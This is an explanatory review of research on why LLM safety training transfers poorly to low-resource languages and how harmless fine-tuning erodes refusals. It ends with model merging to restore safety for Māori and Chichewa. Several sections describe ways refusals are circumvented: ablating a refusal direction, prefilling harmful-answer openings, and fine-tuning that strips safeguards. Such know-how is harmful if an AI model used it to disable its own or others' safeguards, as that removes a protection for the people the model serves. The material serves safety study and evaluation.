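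A systematic review shows how little other evidence there is. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, searched about 1,500 records and kept 50 studies, but tested no models themselves. These studies repeatedly found that safety training works less well in languages with little text, which the reviewers attribute mainly to uneven pretraining data and a shortage of preference data from native speakers. They list only three safety benchmarks for African languages, one of them Faruna's. Several of the reviewers also worked on two of the experiments described below, so these papers' agreement is less independent than it looks.

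### What a low refusal rate can hide

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may have understood it and complied, failed to understand it, or grasped the subject but produced something useless. Neither a refusal rate nor a count of harmful answers can distinguish these cases.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 400 harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with Nigerian languages. For a sample of the answers, two native speakers per language judged whether each one was harmful, whether it was helpful, and whether it showed that the model had understood the request. The table gives percentages of all requests.

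| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Yoruba | Harmful in English | Harmful in Yoruba | Understood in Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 | 55 | 13 | 6 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 | 1 | 18 | 41 | 72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 0 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| Aya 101 | 5 | 0 | 60 | 25 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 0 | 34 | 11 | 8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 8 |

Qwen3 32B understood hardly any of the Yoruba requests, so its rate of harmful answers, the lowest of any model tested, doesn't show that it is safe in Yoruba. In Pidgin, where it understood 87 percent of the requests, it gave harmful answers to 28 percent, over twice its English rate. GPT-4o mini's problem is more dangerous, because it understood most of the Yoruba requests and refused almost none. Training on 101 languages, including Yoruba, did not solve this for Aya 101. Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that refusals can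 carry over to Yoruba, but its weights are not public.

The comprehension scores are flawed. GPT-4o mini scored only 50 percent in English, which it plainly understands, while refusing 47 percent of the requests. The annotators probably counted many of its short refusals as failures to understand.

A larger comparison suggests that the drop in refusals outside English mostly produces off-target answers rather than harmful ones. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", which are off-target replies that neither refuse nor comply. The refusal rate averaged 78.1 percent in English and 62.7 percent in six African languages. Harmful answers rose only from 15.8 to 17.2 percent, while deflections rose from 6.1 to 20.1 percent. Results varied widely between models, and Claude Haiku 4.5's harmful answers rose from 13.9 to 32.6 percent.

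The small open-weight models that a community could afford to run are the most likely to misunderstand requests in its language. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, asked models to summarise in English the goal of each harmful request. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did so correctly for 99.2 percent of the English requests, but for only 10 to 48 percent of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In a separate test, the models answered the requests after reading a web page on the subject, and an automated audit examined the answers that a first check had marked as harmless. Real refusals made up 70 percent of these answers when the request was in English but 27 percent when it was in Igbo, and another 71 percent of the Igbo answers were unusable. For the closed models, real refusals remained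 the largest group in every language.

These failures have different consequences for the person typing:

- A model that doesn't understand harmful requests offers some accidental protection, but it doesn't understand harmless ones either. Someone who asks in Igbo whether two medicines are safe together gets nothing from it.
- A model that understands and complies can give dangerous advice in fluent language, which the reader has little reason to doubt. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI open-weight model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people.
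- A useless answer wastes a fluent speaker's time but can mislead a learner, who may take garbled sentences for good ones. It also lacks what a good refusal can offer a person in distress, such as the suggestion to call somebody.

A community therefore needs its own speakers to score comprehension and harm separately. Software can't yet replace them. When Akinode and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label answers, it agreed with the majority of three native speakers 80 percent of the time in Swahili but only 57 percent in Amharic. The study's averages depend on GPT-4.1's labels, so small differences between languages mean little.

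### Looking for the refusal signal inside the model

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside the models to find out why they fail to refuse, which counting refusals doesn't explain. They used Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and began with a public set of English questions that an assistant should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these to produce literal versions, then rewrote each question as people in the community might naturally ask it, keeping the harmful intent, to produce localised versions.

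Each layer of a model turns every token in a prompt into a list of several thousand numbers, called a hidden state. Oppong and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. They averaged these states over harmful English prompts and subtracted the average over safe English prompts. The result, r_en, is the English refusal direction. The name fits because, in earlier experiments, models stopped refusing when researchers removed a direction of this kind from their hidden states.

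They then calculated the same difference for each African language, r_L, and measured how much of it lies along the English direction:

retained signal (%) = 100 × (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A score of 100 means harmful prompts in Twi move the hidden state as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. Zero means they don't move it along that direction, and a negative score means they move it the opposite way.

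Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with an English difference of (4, 0) and a Twi difference of (0.2, 3). The retained signal would be 0.8 / 16, or 5 percent. The model would still distinguish harmful from safe prompts in Twi, because 3 is a large difference, but that difference would be in a direction unrelated to refusing.

The study reports scores for twelve pairs of model and language, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). Eleven pairs retained less than 10 percent of the English signal, and six of those had negative scores on the literal prompts. The exception was Llama in Swahili, which retained about 27 percent. Localising the prompts changed the scores by only a few points.

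This is good evidence that the English mechanism doesn't automatically activate in these languages, but the exact percentages are doubtful. The safe prompts came from a safety collection for English, translated sentences for Twi, and a general instruction dataset for the other three languages, so part of each difference may reflect the kind of text rather than its harmfulness. The scores also predicted behaviour poorly. Almost none of the signal remained in Hausa in any model, yet the models were more likely to begin a standard refusal in Hausa (3.6 percent) than in Swahili (0.2 percent).

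### How a model can register harm and still answer

Aziz and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from similar measurements. They built a harmfulness direction from ten well-resourced languages and scored prompts in the other languages by how far their hidden states lay along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least an 85 percent chance of outscoring a randomly chosen harmless one, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower than they did in well-resourced languages.

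In an invented example, harmful English prompts score about 8, harmless ones score about 2, and the model tends to refuse above 5. In Swahili, the harmful prompts score 4 and the harmless ones −2. The gap is as wide as in English, but the harmful prompts never reach 5, so the model answers them. When the researchers added more of the direction to the hidden states, the models refused many of the requests they had answered before, which supports this explanation. The models still answered some prompts, so a low score can't be the whole cause.

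This can be consistent with the four-language study, because a small movement along the English direction may be enough to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones but too small to trigger a refusal.

However, the model may register less than Aziz's test suggests. The harmless prompts in that test were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) replaced prompts of that kind with harmless ones that resemble harmful requests, as a question about killing a frozen computer program might. In Qwen2.5 7B, the chance of ranking a pair correctly stayed at 99 percent in French but fell from 99 to 79 percent in Swahili and from 98 to 56 percent in Amharic. Guessing would give 50 percent. A second model gave similar results. In Swahili and Amharic, then, the hidden state seems to reflect alarming words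 or topics more than what the person wants. A model like this could have trouble telling the earlier example of a grandmother's question about preparing a bird for a feast from a cruel one.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) made the strongest claim for a shared mechanism. It used a direction taken from one language in which refusals worked to switch refusals off in others. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the method on Qwen2.5 14B with three new languages. The model complied with 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, 87.9 percent in Bashkir and 92.0 percent in Tajik. Adding the English direction cut compliance to 1 percent in Belarusian but only to 43 percent in Tajik. Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language.

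The mechanism therefore looks shared among languages where safety training already works, and only partly available in others. Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, so the 92 percent rate for Tajik probably includes some useless answers.

### Why translated tests miss local harms

Most multilingual safety tests are translated from English, so they cover only the harms that the original writers thought of. For example, people in many Aboriginal communities in Australia avoid saying the name of someone who has recently died, and hearing it can cause distress. Most English speakers consider naming the dead ordinary and often kind, so a test translated from English would have no question about it, and a model that used the name repeatedly would still pass.

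Localised tests vary in how much they change the prompts. In one Swahili pair that Oppong and colleagues print, the localised version only replaces *bandia*, the word for "fake", with the loanword *feki*. That helps explain why their literal and localised prompts produced such similar results. Akinode and colleagues changed more, moving English prompts into African settings with local institutions and places and having people in Nigeria write 343 new ones. Anyanwu and colleagues wrote 228 of their 400 prompts for Nigerian circumstances, including stereotypes about the country's own ethnic groups. Stereotyping prompts produced the most harmful answers in Pidgin, at 44 percent.

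Changing a prompt's setting can affect the result more than changing its language. Akinode and colleagues tested GPT-4o in English and seven African languages. On average, it gave harmful answers to 13.5 percent of the directly translated prompts and 27.5 percent of the prompts adapted to local settings. In English alone, the figure rose from 3 to 23 percent. Much of the weakness therefore lies in what the requests are about, and a tester who used English prompts without local settings would have missed it.

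A test also has to include harmless local requests, because a model can fail by refusing them. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found in *IndicSafe* that some models refused too many harmless prompts in less common South Asian scripts. Across 12 languages, identical prompts received the same safety judgment only 12.8 percent of the time.

Models built for a region aren't necessarily safer. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a safety test based on Indonesian society and found that Indonesian models often gave unsafe answers, particularly in colloquial speech and in local languages such as Javanese and Minangkabau.

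Nearly all of the languages in these studies have over a million speakers, far more than a language like Kwak'wala. A small open-weight model would probably misunderstand most requests in Kwak'wala, harmful or not, and so look safe in a test that counted only harmful answers. Continued pretraining on the community's texts is meant to fix that misunderstanding, which would also remove the accidental protection. Llama 3.1 8B's results in two languages suggest what could change. It understood 8 percent of the Yoruba requests and answered 11 percent harmfully, while in Pidgin it understood 50 percent and answered 46 percent harmfully. Better comprehension doesn't have to lead to more harmful answers, as Gemini 2.0 Flash shows, but a community can't assume that a model that learns its language will also refuse harmful requests in it. Fine-tuning itself can also damage the refusals a model already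 has.

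## What does harmless fine-tuning do to safety training?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training examples contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with two chat models, Meta's Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained each one on Alpaca and on Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers, then sent it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. After one pass through Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2 and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 2 lost more refusals when the researchers used smaller batches of examples and a higher learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

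Later open-weight models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with five passes over 100 Alpaca examples. When training updated every weight, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 6 to 75 percent. In Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 7 to 64 percent. Llama's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, also fell from 69 to 55 percent, so a careful team would have noticed that something had gone wrong.

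The damage from LoRA is harder to notice. Training on 100 examples did not weaken either model's refusals, but after 5,000, Llama gave harmful answers to 45 percent of the requests and Qwen to 9 percent. Llama's MMLU score fell by only about 3 points, so a community that trained it this way could have a capable assistant and no obvious sign that it had lost many of its refusals. A good safety score before training is not much reassurance either. When Guo and colleagues first gave Llama 256 extra safety examples, its rate of harmful answers fell to zero, but 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 86 percent.

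### Harmless examples in nine languages

All of that training and testing was in English. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment on other languages in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They had Google's Gemini write 1,000 harmless prompts and answers in English, in the style of Dolly, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog.

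The team used LoRA to tune six instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, two each from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They trained each model on one language at a time, for either one or three passes through the data, and repeated every run with three random seeds, which fix chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. Including the untuned models and some extra runs, they evaluated 357 models.

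The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics. The team gave each model these requests in English and in the language it was trained in. Native speakers first corrected the translated requests. Software translated the answers back into English, and another model judged whether each one complied. The compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

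The most worrying result for a language community came from Gemma 3 4B, which complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese after training in that language. Yet in the English test, most versions of this model trained in other languages complied less often than the original, so a team that tested only in English could have concluded that fine-tuning had made the model safer.

Hawkins and colleagues report exact rates only for the three smallest models and three of the languages. The table gives compliance rates in percent after one pass through the data. LoRA's scaling factor is s, and a larger s strengthens the learned correction. The main experiment used s = 8, and the gentler runs used s = 2.

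| Model | Tuned in | English test, before | English test, s = 2 | English test, s = 8 | Test in tuning language, before | Test in tuning language, s = 2 | Test in tuning language, s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
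| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Fine-tuning made Gemma 3 1B refuse less in every test, and training in Hindi reduced its refusals in English even more than training in English did. Results for Llama 3.2 1B were mixed. After Hindi training at s = 8, its compliance rose by 16 points in English and fell by 9 in Hindi, but at s = 2 it rose slightly in Hindi. Whether compliance rises or falls can therefore depend on a technical setting that few communities would think of as a safety decision.

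The falls in Qwen3 0.6B's compliance probably don't mean that it became safer. The model complied with 83 percent of the harmful English requests before anyone tuned it, so it had few refusals to lose. After training it also answered fewer harmless requests, which suggests that it was breaking down. The same happened to some other models when the team extended training to five passes, with compliance often dropping to zero. A low score can come from a model that no longer works, as it can from small models that misunderstand Yoruba or Igbo.

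Compliance with harmful requests may have risen in other models partly because training made them better at answering anything at all. Most of them started with lower compliance in the other languages than in English, perhaps because they wrote those languages badly. This explanation would not make the extra answers less harmful. But changes in general ability did not consistently match changes in refusals. Scores on a short version of MMLU rose along with compliance in Gemma 3 1B, but fell as compliance rose in Llama 3.2 1B.

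#### The Irish exception

Of the nine languages, Irish has the least text online, which makes it the closest to the languages that communities are trying to revive. In Gemma 3 1B, training in each of the other eight languages sharply raised compliance, but training in Irish did not.

Native speakers checked a tenth of the translated training examples and found 17 percent of the Irish ones inaccurate, compared with 2 percent or less in every other language. The software that translated answers back into English was right only 74 percent of the time for Irish, so the judge often saw a distorted answer. The Irish versions may have kept refusing harmful requests, learned little from poorly translated examples, or given harmful answers that the judge failed to recognise. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that small languages are safe.

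The Irish result is consistent with a broader pattern. In the two smallest Llama and Gemma models, the rises measured in the tuning language were larger for languages with more online text (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.70). This is only weak evidence, because there were nine languages and translation quality also varied with the amount of text. It would fit the idea that a model needs some command of a language before it can do harm in it.

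#### Limits of the experiment

The team chose small models because people can tune them cheaply and run them on a phone. A smaller check on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters used only English and Hindi, with the gentler setting. On the English test, Llama's compliance rose more after English training than after Hindi training. The Qwen models' compliance started high and fell. The difference between model families therefore persists at these sizes, but nobody can tell from this how a much larger model would behave.

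The researchers chose a strong main LoRA setting, partly to bring out risks, but it was not outlandish. They roughly measure LoRA's strength by multiplying s by the learning rate, and by that measure their main setting equals the one Guo and colleagues used. The weaker settings also raised compliance in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, though by less in English.

A more basic problem is what counts as "compliance". SORRY-Bench covers bomb-making and death threats, but also medical, legal and financial advice that a chatbot may not be qualified to give. A model that becomes more willing to discuss a fever therefore scores as less safe. People in a village two days from the nearest clinic might disagree with that scoring, and would want to see results for each topic before deciding what safety the model had lost.

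### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Why should a lesson in summarising or translating affect how a model responds to a request for a bomb recipe? One explanation is that the opening of an answer largely decides the rest: once a model has written "I cannot", the likely continuation is a refusal. Safety training can therefore reduce harmful answers by changing little more than the opening. In simplified form:

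P(harmful answer) = P(opening that doesn't refuse) × P(harmful continuation after that opening)

Suppose safety training lowers the first probability to 0.02 and leaves the second at 0.9, so the model gives a harmful answer 1.8 percent of the time. A community then trains it on examples in which every answer gets straight to the point. The model learns nothing about harm from these examples, but if they raise the first probability to 0.5 and the second stays at 0.9, it gives a harmful answer 45 percent of the time.

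Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested this by writing the start of the model's answers themselves. The pretrained version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69 percent of requests. When the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2 percent. They then began the chat version's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and it produced harmful content 42 percent of the time.

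In another experiment in the same paper, training Llama 2 on the harmless task of summarising conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 23 percent. When the researchers repeated the training but kept the probabilities of the first five tokens of each answer close to their original values, the rate rose only to 3 percent.

In the same paper, Google's Gemma 1.1 7B opened its answers to harmful requests with "I am unable" about as regularly as Llama 2 opened with its own stock phrases. Yet ordinary training on the same summaries left Gemma's rate almost unchanged, at 2 percent, so a formulaic opening evidently doesn't make a model fragile by itself.

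Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, studied why such openings are easy to overwrite. About half of Llama 3 8B's answers to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". The researchers taught a model either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence unrelated to the request. It learned both almost perfectly in around 100 steps, which suggests that it had attached a string of words to a type of prompt and learned little about why the request was harmful.

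Training on replies that explain the particular harm held up slightly better under further fine-tuning than training on fixed refusals. Mistral 7B trained on fixed refusals gave harmful answers to 24 percent of test requests, and further fine-tuning raised this to 87 percent. When the model was trained on tailored replies, the rate rose from 11 to 70 percent. Stock phrasing can explain only part of the loss of safety.

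None of this research covers what happens when an adapted model answers in a different language. If refusals depend on a few English words at the start of an answer, a model that answers in Māori may not have learned equivalent openings. The Māori training examples would then largely determine how its answers begin.

### Refusal directions that shift

Another explanation involves the refusal direction described in the previous section, which is the average difference between a model's hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts. After fine-tuning changes the weights to suit a new task, harmful prompts may move the hidden state in a somewhat different direction, and the later layers that produce a refusal may respond to it less.

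Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, measured this shift in three Llama and Qwen models while training them on logic problems and general conversation. They computed the direction before training (r₀) and again at each checkpoint (rₜ), and compared the two:

cos θ = (r₀ · rₜ) / (|r₀| |rₜ|)

Here |r| is the length of r. A value of 1 means the direction hasn't changed, and 0 means the new direction is unrelated to the old one. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data. It drifted strongly in the layers near the output in every model.

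To test whether the drift matters, Du and colleagues penalized movement of the hidden states along the original direction during training. The models kept more of their refusals. This is better evidence than the drift alone, but the penalty also limits other changes that might have caused some of the damage. A strong penalty made the models worse at the task they were supposed to learn.

Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning shifts. *RefusalGuard* (2026) distinguishes two possibilities. Harmful prompts may move away from the region of hidden states that triggers refusal, or the region itself may change shape. Guo and colleagues argue that the model still detects harm after fine-tuning but stops acting on it. They used each layer's hidden state to calculate which words the model would produce if it stopped there. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle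 and later layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher.

Copying the final layer's hidden state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97 percent of the original preference for refusing. But that hidden state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it was bound to restore most of the preference. A simpler and more convincing test was to start each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". This cut the share of requests that got harmful answers from 60 to 2 percent on one fine-tuned model and from 86 to 35 percent on another. An apology contains no information about weapons or fraud, so the models must have kept some ability to refuse.

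But a community can't use how much a model changes internally as a warning sign. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far training moved a similar direction in their six models. In the two Llama models, compliance rose most when the direction moved least. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, refusals increased when the direction moved only a little. Training in English moved the direction furthest in five of the six models, yet often changed compliance the least.

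### Examples that pull a model back

Another explanation concerns the training examples. For each example, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that would make the desired answer more likely. The gradient is small if the model would already have given nearly that answer, and large if the model was unlikely to give it.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that large gradients tend to undo instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in full, polite sentences, so an example whose correct answer is a single word produces a large gradient. The resulting update moves the weights back towards those of the pretrained model, which never learned to refuse, and the model loses some of its refusals along with its habit of replying in full sentences.

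The researchers sorted Dolly's 15,000 examples by gradient size and trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 7B on different selections of 3,000. The original model gave harmful answers to 2 percent of test requests. The rate rose to 18 percent for the copy trained on the examples with the largest gradients, 13 percent for the copy trained on random examples, and 6 percent for the copy trained on examples with mid-sized gradients. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same order. Training on the largest-gradient examples also left both models' word probabilities closer to those of their pretrained versions than training on the mid-sized ones did, as the explanation predicts.

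The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. Bach and colleagues tested whether large gradients point back towards the pretrained weights and found only modest correlations (0.18 to 0.41), and only in the last layer. They say the relationship is complex.

Guo and colleagues also ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched the direction of those from harmful training data. Fine-tuning on even the 100 least similar examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers to 53 percent, compared with 76 percent for a random 100. This ranking used the direction of the gradients, whereas Bach's used their size, so the two findings don't contradict each other. Choosing examples by either method reduced the damage without preventing it.

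An experiment in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* fits the idea that the harm to safety comes from unfamiliar answers. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, but replaced the original answers with the model's own. Its safety score worsened far less than with the original answers, and with Dolly it improved after one pass. The model presumably already assigned high probability to its own answers, so training on them would have produced small gradients.

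For communities, dictionaries and word lists are often the easiest sources to turn into prompts and answers, and an answer may be a single word, such as the word for "river". Bach's team found that large gradients came mostly from short-answer tasks like these. A model fine-tuned as a vocabulary tutor could therefore lose more refusals than one fine-tuned as a storyteller on the same number of examples, though nobody appears to have compared them.

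### What one test in English can miss

Safety scores are unstable, and fine-tuning makes them more so. Fraser and colleagues tuned Llama and Mistral models on Dolly and Alpaca, changing only the random seed between runs, and tested them on the English version of SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, a tuned Llama model complied with 73 or 82 percent of the requests, depending on the seed. Scores also varied between repeated tests of the same model, generally more after fine-tuning than before. One tuned model responded to the same prompt asking for abuse of Asian students by criticizing the user for xenophobia once and writing the abuse another time.

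This study may overstate the damage to safety training. The paper describes its two models as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions. If the team used those, some of the rise in compliance would come from teaching the models to answer requests, not from removing refusals. The variation between runs would be real either way.

Much of the variation within one model comes from temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely token. In tests on models in general, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that 19 percent of prompts sometimes drew a refusal and sometimes an answer at a temperature of 1, compared with 8 percent at a temperature of 0. Testing each prompt only once gave the wrong verdict for about 8 percent of them.

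Refusals of harmless requests may be even less stable. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared pairs of Qwen3 8B models whose training differed only in the random seed. Within each pair, the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2 percentage points, but the rate of refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous differed by up to 8 points. Whether an adapted model lectures the grandmother in the earlier example about protected wildlife could therefore depend partly on the seed. The study also found that longer training could make a model refuse fewer harmless requests but comply with more harmful ones.

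Chance matters more in a short test, and a community will probably have to write a short one. Suppose it has 50 harmful requests and a model that would answer 20 percent of all such requests. The standard error of the measured rate is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

The test would give a result between 9 and 31 percent about 19 times in 20. Two models with the same tendency could easily score 12 and 28 percent, and the community might confidently publish the wrong one.

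More questions would narrow that range, but they would not help if all of them were in English. In Gemma 3 4B, compliance fell in English while it quadrupled in the tuning language. Llama 3.2 1B showed the reverse after Hindi training, so an English test would raise an alarm even though the model had become less compliant in Hindi. A community that tests its model once, in English, can't tell which of these changes has occurred. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for checking and repairing fine-tuned models, uses several safety tests because its developers consider any single one unreliable.

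A more useful test would put the same requests, including harmless ones, to the model before and after training, in English and in the community's language, and collect several answers to each. With 50 requests, two languages, three answers each and two versions of the model, someone must read 600 answers, half of them in the community's language. Kwak'wala has perhaps a hundred fluent speakers, many of them probably elderly, so this is a lot to ask of them. Repeating the training with other seeds would multiply the work again. A community might reasonably use the speakers' time on fewer requests about the harms it fears most, and accept that small differences between scores mean nothing.

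### From small models to a community's own text

Most language projects would differ from these experiments in several ways, the first being the size of the model. The controlled tests of harmless training on open-weight models described here stop at 14 billion parameters, and harmless training may remove fewer refusals from larger models. But size alone doesn't protect refusals. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which LoRA training on deliberately harmful examples removed almost all refusals from a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. The results would carry over only if harmless training disturbed the same mechanism in a large model, which needs testing on the particular model a community plans to use.

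Differences between upstream models may matter more than size. In these studies, Gemma 1.1 hardly changed under training that damaged Llama 2, and Qwen2.5 7B withstood LoRA training on 5,000 examples much better than Llama 3.1 8B did. Newer models are not always sturdier. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), training on the full set of 5,000 Dolly examples lowered Qwen3 8B's score on the study's safety scale from about 5 to below 1. A community can't tell from a model's good reputation in English whether it will keep its refusals after fine-tuning.

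A community's own text, such as a transcript of an elder describing a seal hunt, would also sound less like a chatbot than Hawkins's examples, which were translations of answers written by Gemini. If unfamiliar answers cause most of the damage, authentic text could weaken refusals more than the translations did. That prediction rests on experiments in English, and the finding that English training displaced most models further than training in other languages is some evidence against it.

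Many communities will also begin with continued pretraining, which none of these experiments tested, since they all used prompts with answers. The University of Waikato team reported that continued pretraining erased their models' chat ability, and it would probably erase refusals too. The amount of text also matters. LoRA protected Llama 3.1 8B less as the training set grew, and the Kwak'wala manuscripts would come to around two million words, far more than 1,000 short examples.

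Finally, losing refusals matters only if the model understands requests in the language well enough to answer them usefully. The developers say their models support all nine of Hawkins's languages. In a language the model barely knows, training might first make useless answers usable, so compliance would rise because of new ability as well as lost refusals. These two causes need different fixes. Separating them would require a comparison model trained on the same amount of English text, and fluent speakers to judge both comprehension and harm.

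## Can safety training be kept or restored during adaptation?

When a developer publishes both a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version of a model, the difference between their weights contains the safety training. A community can add some of that difference to a model it has trained on its own language, without any further training. This is a form of model merging, which combines models that share a starting point by adding or averaging their weights. Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab tried this in *BYOL* (short for "Bring Your Own Language"; Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), which adapted Google's Gemma 3 to Māori, an Indigenous language, and to Chichewa, a language of Malawi.

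### The BYOL recipe

The team started from the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters and trained a separate copy for each language. Continued pretraining used equal amounts of three kinds of text:

- web pages in the target language, which OpenAI's GPT-5 had rewritten
- English educational web pages that software had translated into the target language
- educational web pages in English, to keep the model from losing its English

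This came to about 745 million tokens for Māori and 433 million for Chichewa. GPT-5's instructions for rewriting were to correct the grammar, reorganise the ideas, expand on the topic, remove toxic or unsafe text, and leave quotations from scripture unchanged.

The rewriting seems to have helped very little. On a set of Chichewa tests, the pretrained 4-billion-parameter Gemma averaged 40.0. Training on raw Chichewa web pages raised the average to 48.8, and training on the rewritten pages raised it to 49.4. With the English and translated text added, it reached 51.8. A community that doesn't want GPT-5 altering how its people write could probably skip the rewriting and lose less than a point. It would also avoid sending its texts to Microsoft's cloud service, where the team ran GPT-5.

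Supervised fine-tuning followed, with about 402,000 Māori and 351,000 English examples. About 90 percent of the Māori examples were machine translations, and the rest came from a Māori version of Alpaca, the English collection that the Waikato team had also translated. The model therefore learned how an assistant replies mostly from examples first written in other languages. The team updated every weight because LoRA gave lower Chichewa scores, even at a rank of 512.

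After merging, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 on Māori tests, compared with 37.0 for Google's instruction-tuned version. Most of these tests were machine-translated, which could favour a model trained on such text. But the score also rose from 26 to 51 percent on a reading test translated by human experts, so the improvement is real. The Waikato team's attempts with an earlier, smaller Gemma had produced nothing usable.

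Community involvement differed between languages. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada, the Government of Nunavut gave the team paired English and Inuktitut texts from news articles and children's books, and helped get a test translated. For Māori and Chichewa, Zamir and colleagues mention only professional translators, who also translated a test. They name no Māori or Malawian body that decided on the data, the release or the intended behaviour. BYOL is therefore good evidence about a technique communities could use, but it is not an example of community-controlled fine-tuning.

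### The merging formula

The team combined its language model with Google's instruction-tuned version like this:

M = G_PT + α(G_IT − G_PT) + β(E − G_PT)

Each letter stands for a complete set of weights:

- G_PT is the pretrained Gemma, the common starting point.
- G_IT is Google's instruction-tuned version, so G_IT − G_PT is everything Google's instruction tuning changed, including the safety training.
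- E is the language expert, meaning the model after continued pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. E − G_PT is everything the team's own training changed.
- α and β set how much of each change goes into the merged model M.

The team used α = 0.4 and β = 0.6. Suppose one weight is 1.0 in the pretrained model, 1.5 in Google's instruction-tuned version and 0.8 in the language expert. The merged weight is:

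1.0 + 0.4 × (1.5 − 1.0) + 0.6 × (0.8 − 1.0) = 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.12 = 1.08

Because α and β add up to 1, the pretrained weights cancel out, leaving a weighted average of the other two models:

M = 0.4 × G_IT + 0.6 × E = 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.08

The merged model receives 40 percent of the change that Google's instruction tuning made to each weight. Behaviour doesn't change in proportion to the weights, so the model may keep more or less than 40 percent of the behaviour that the tuning produced.

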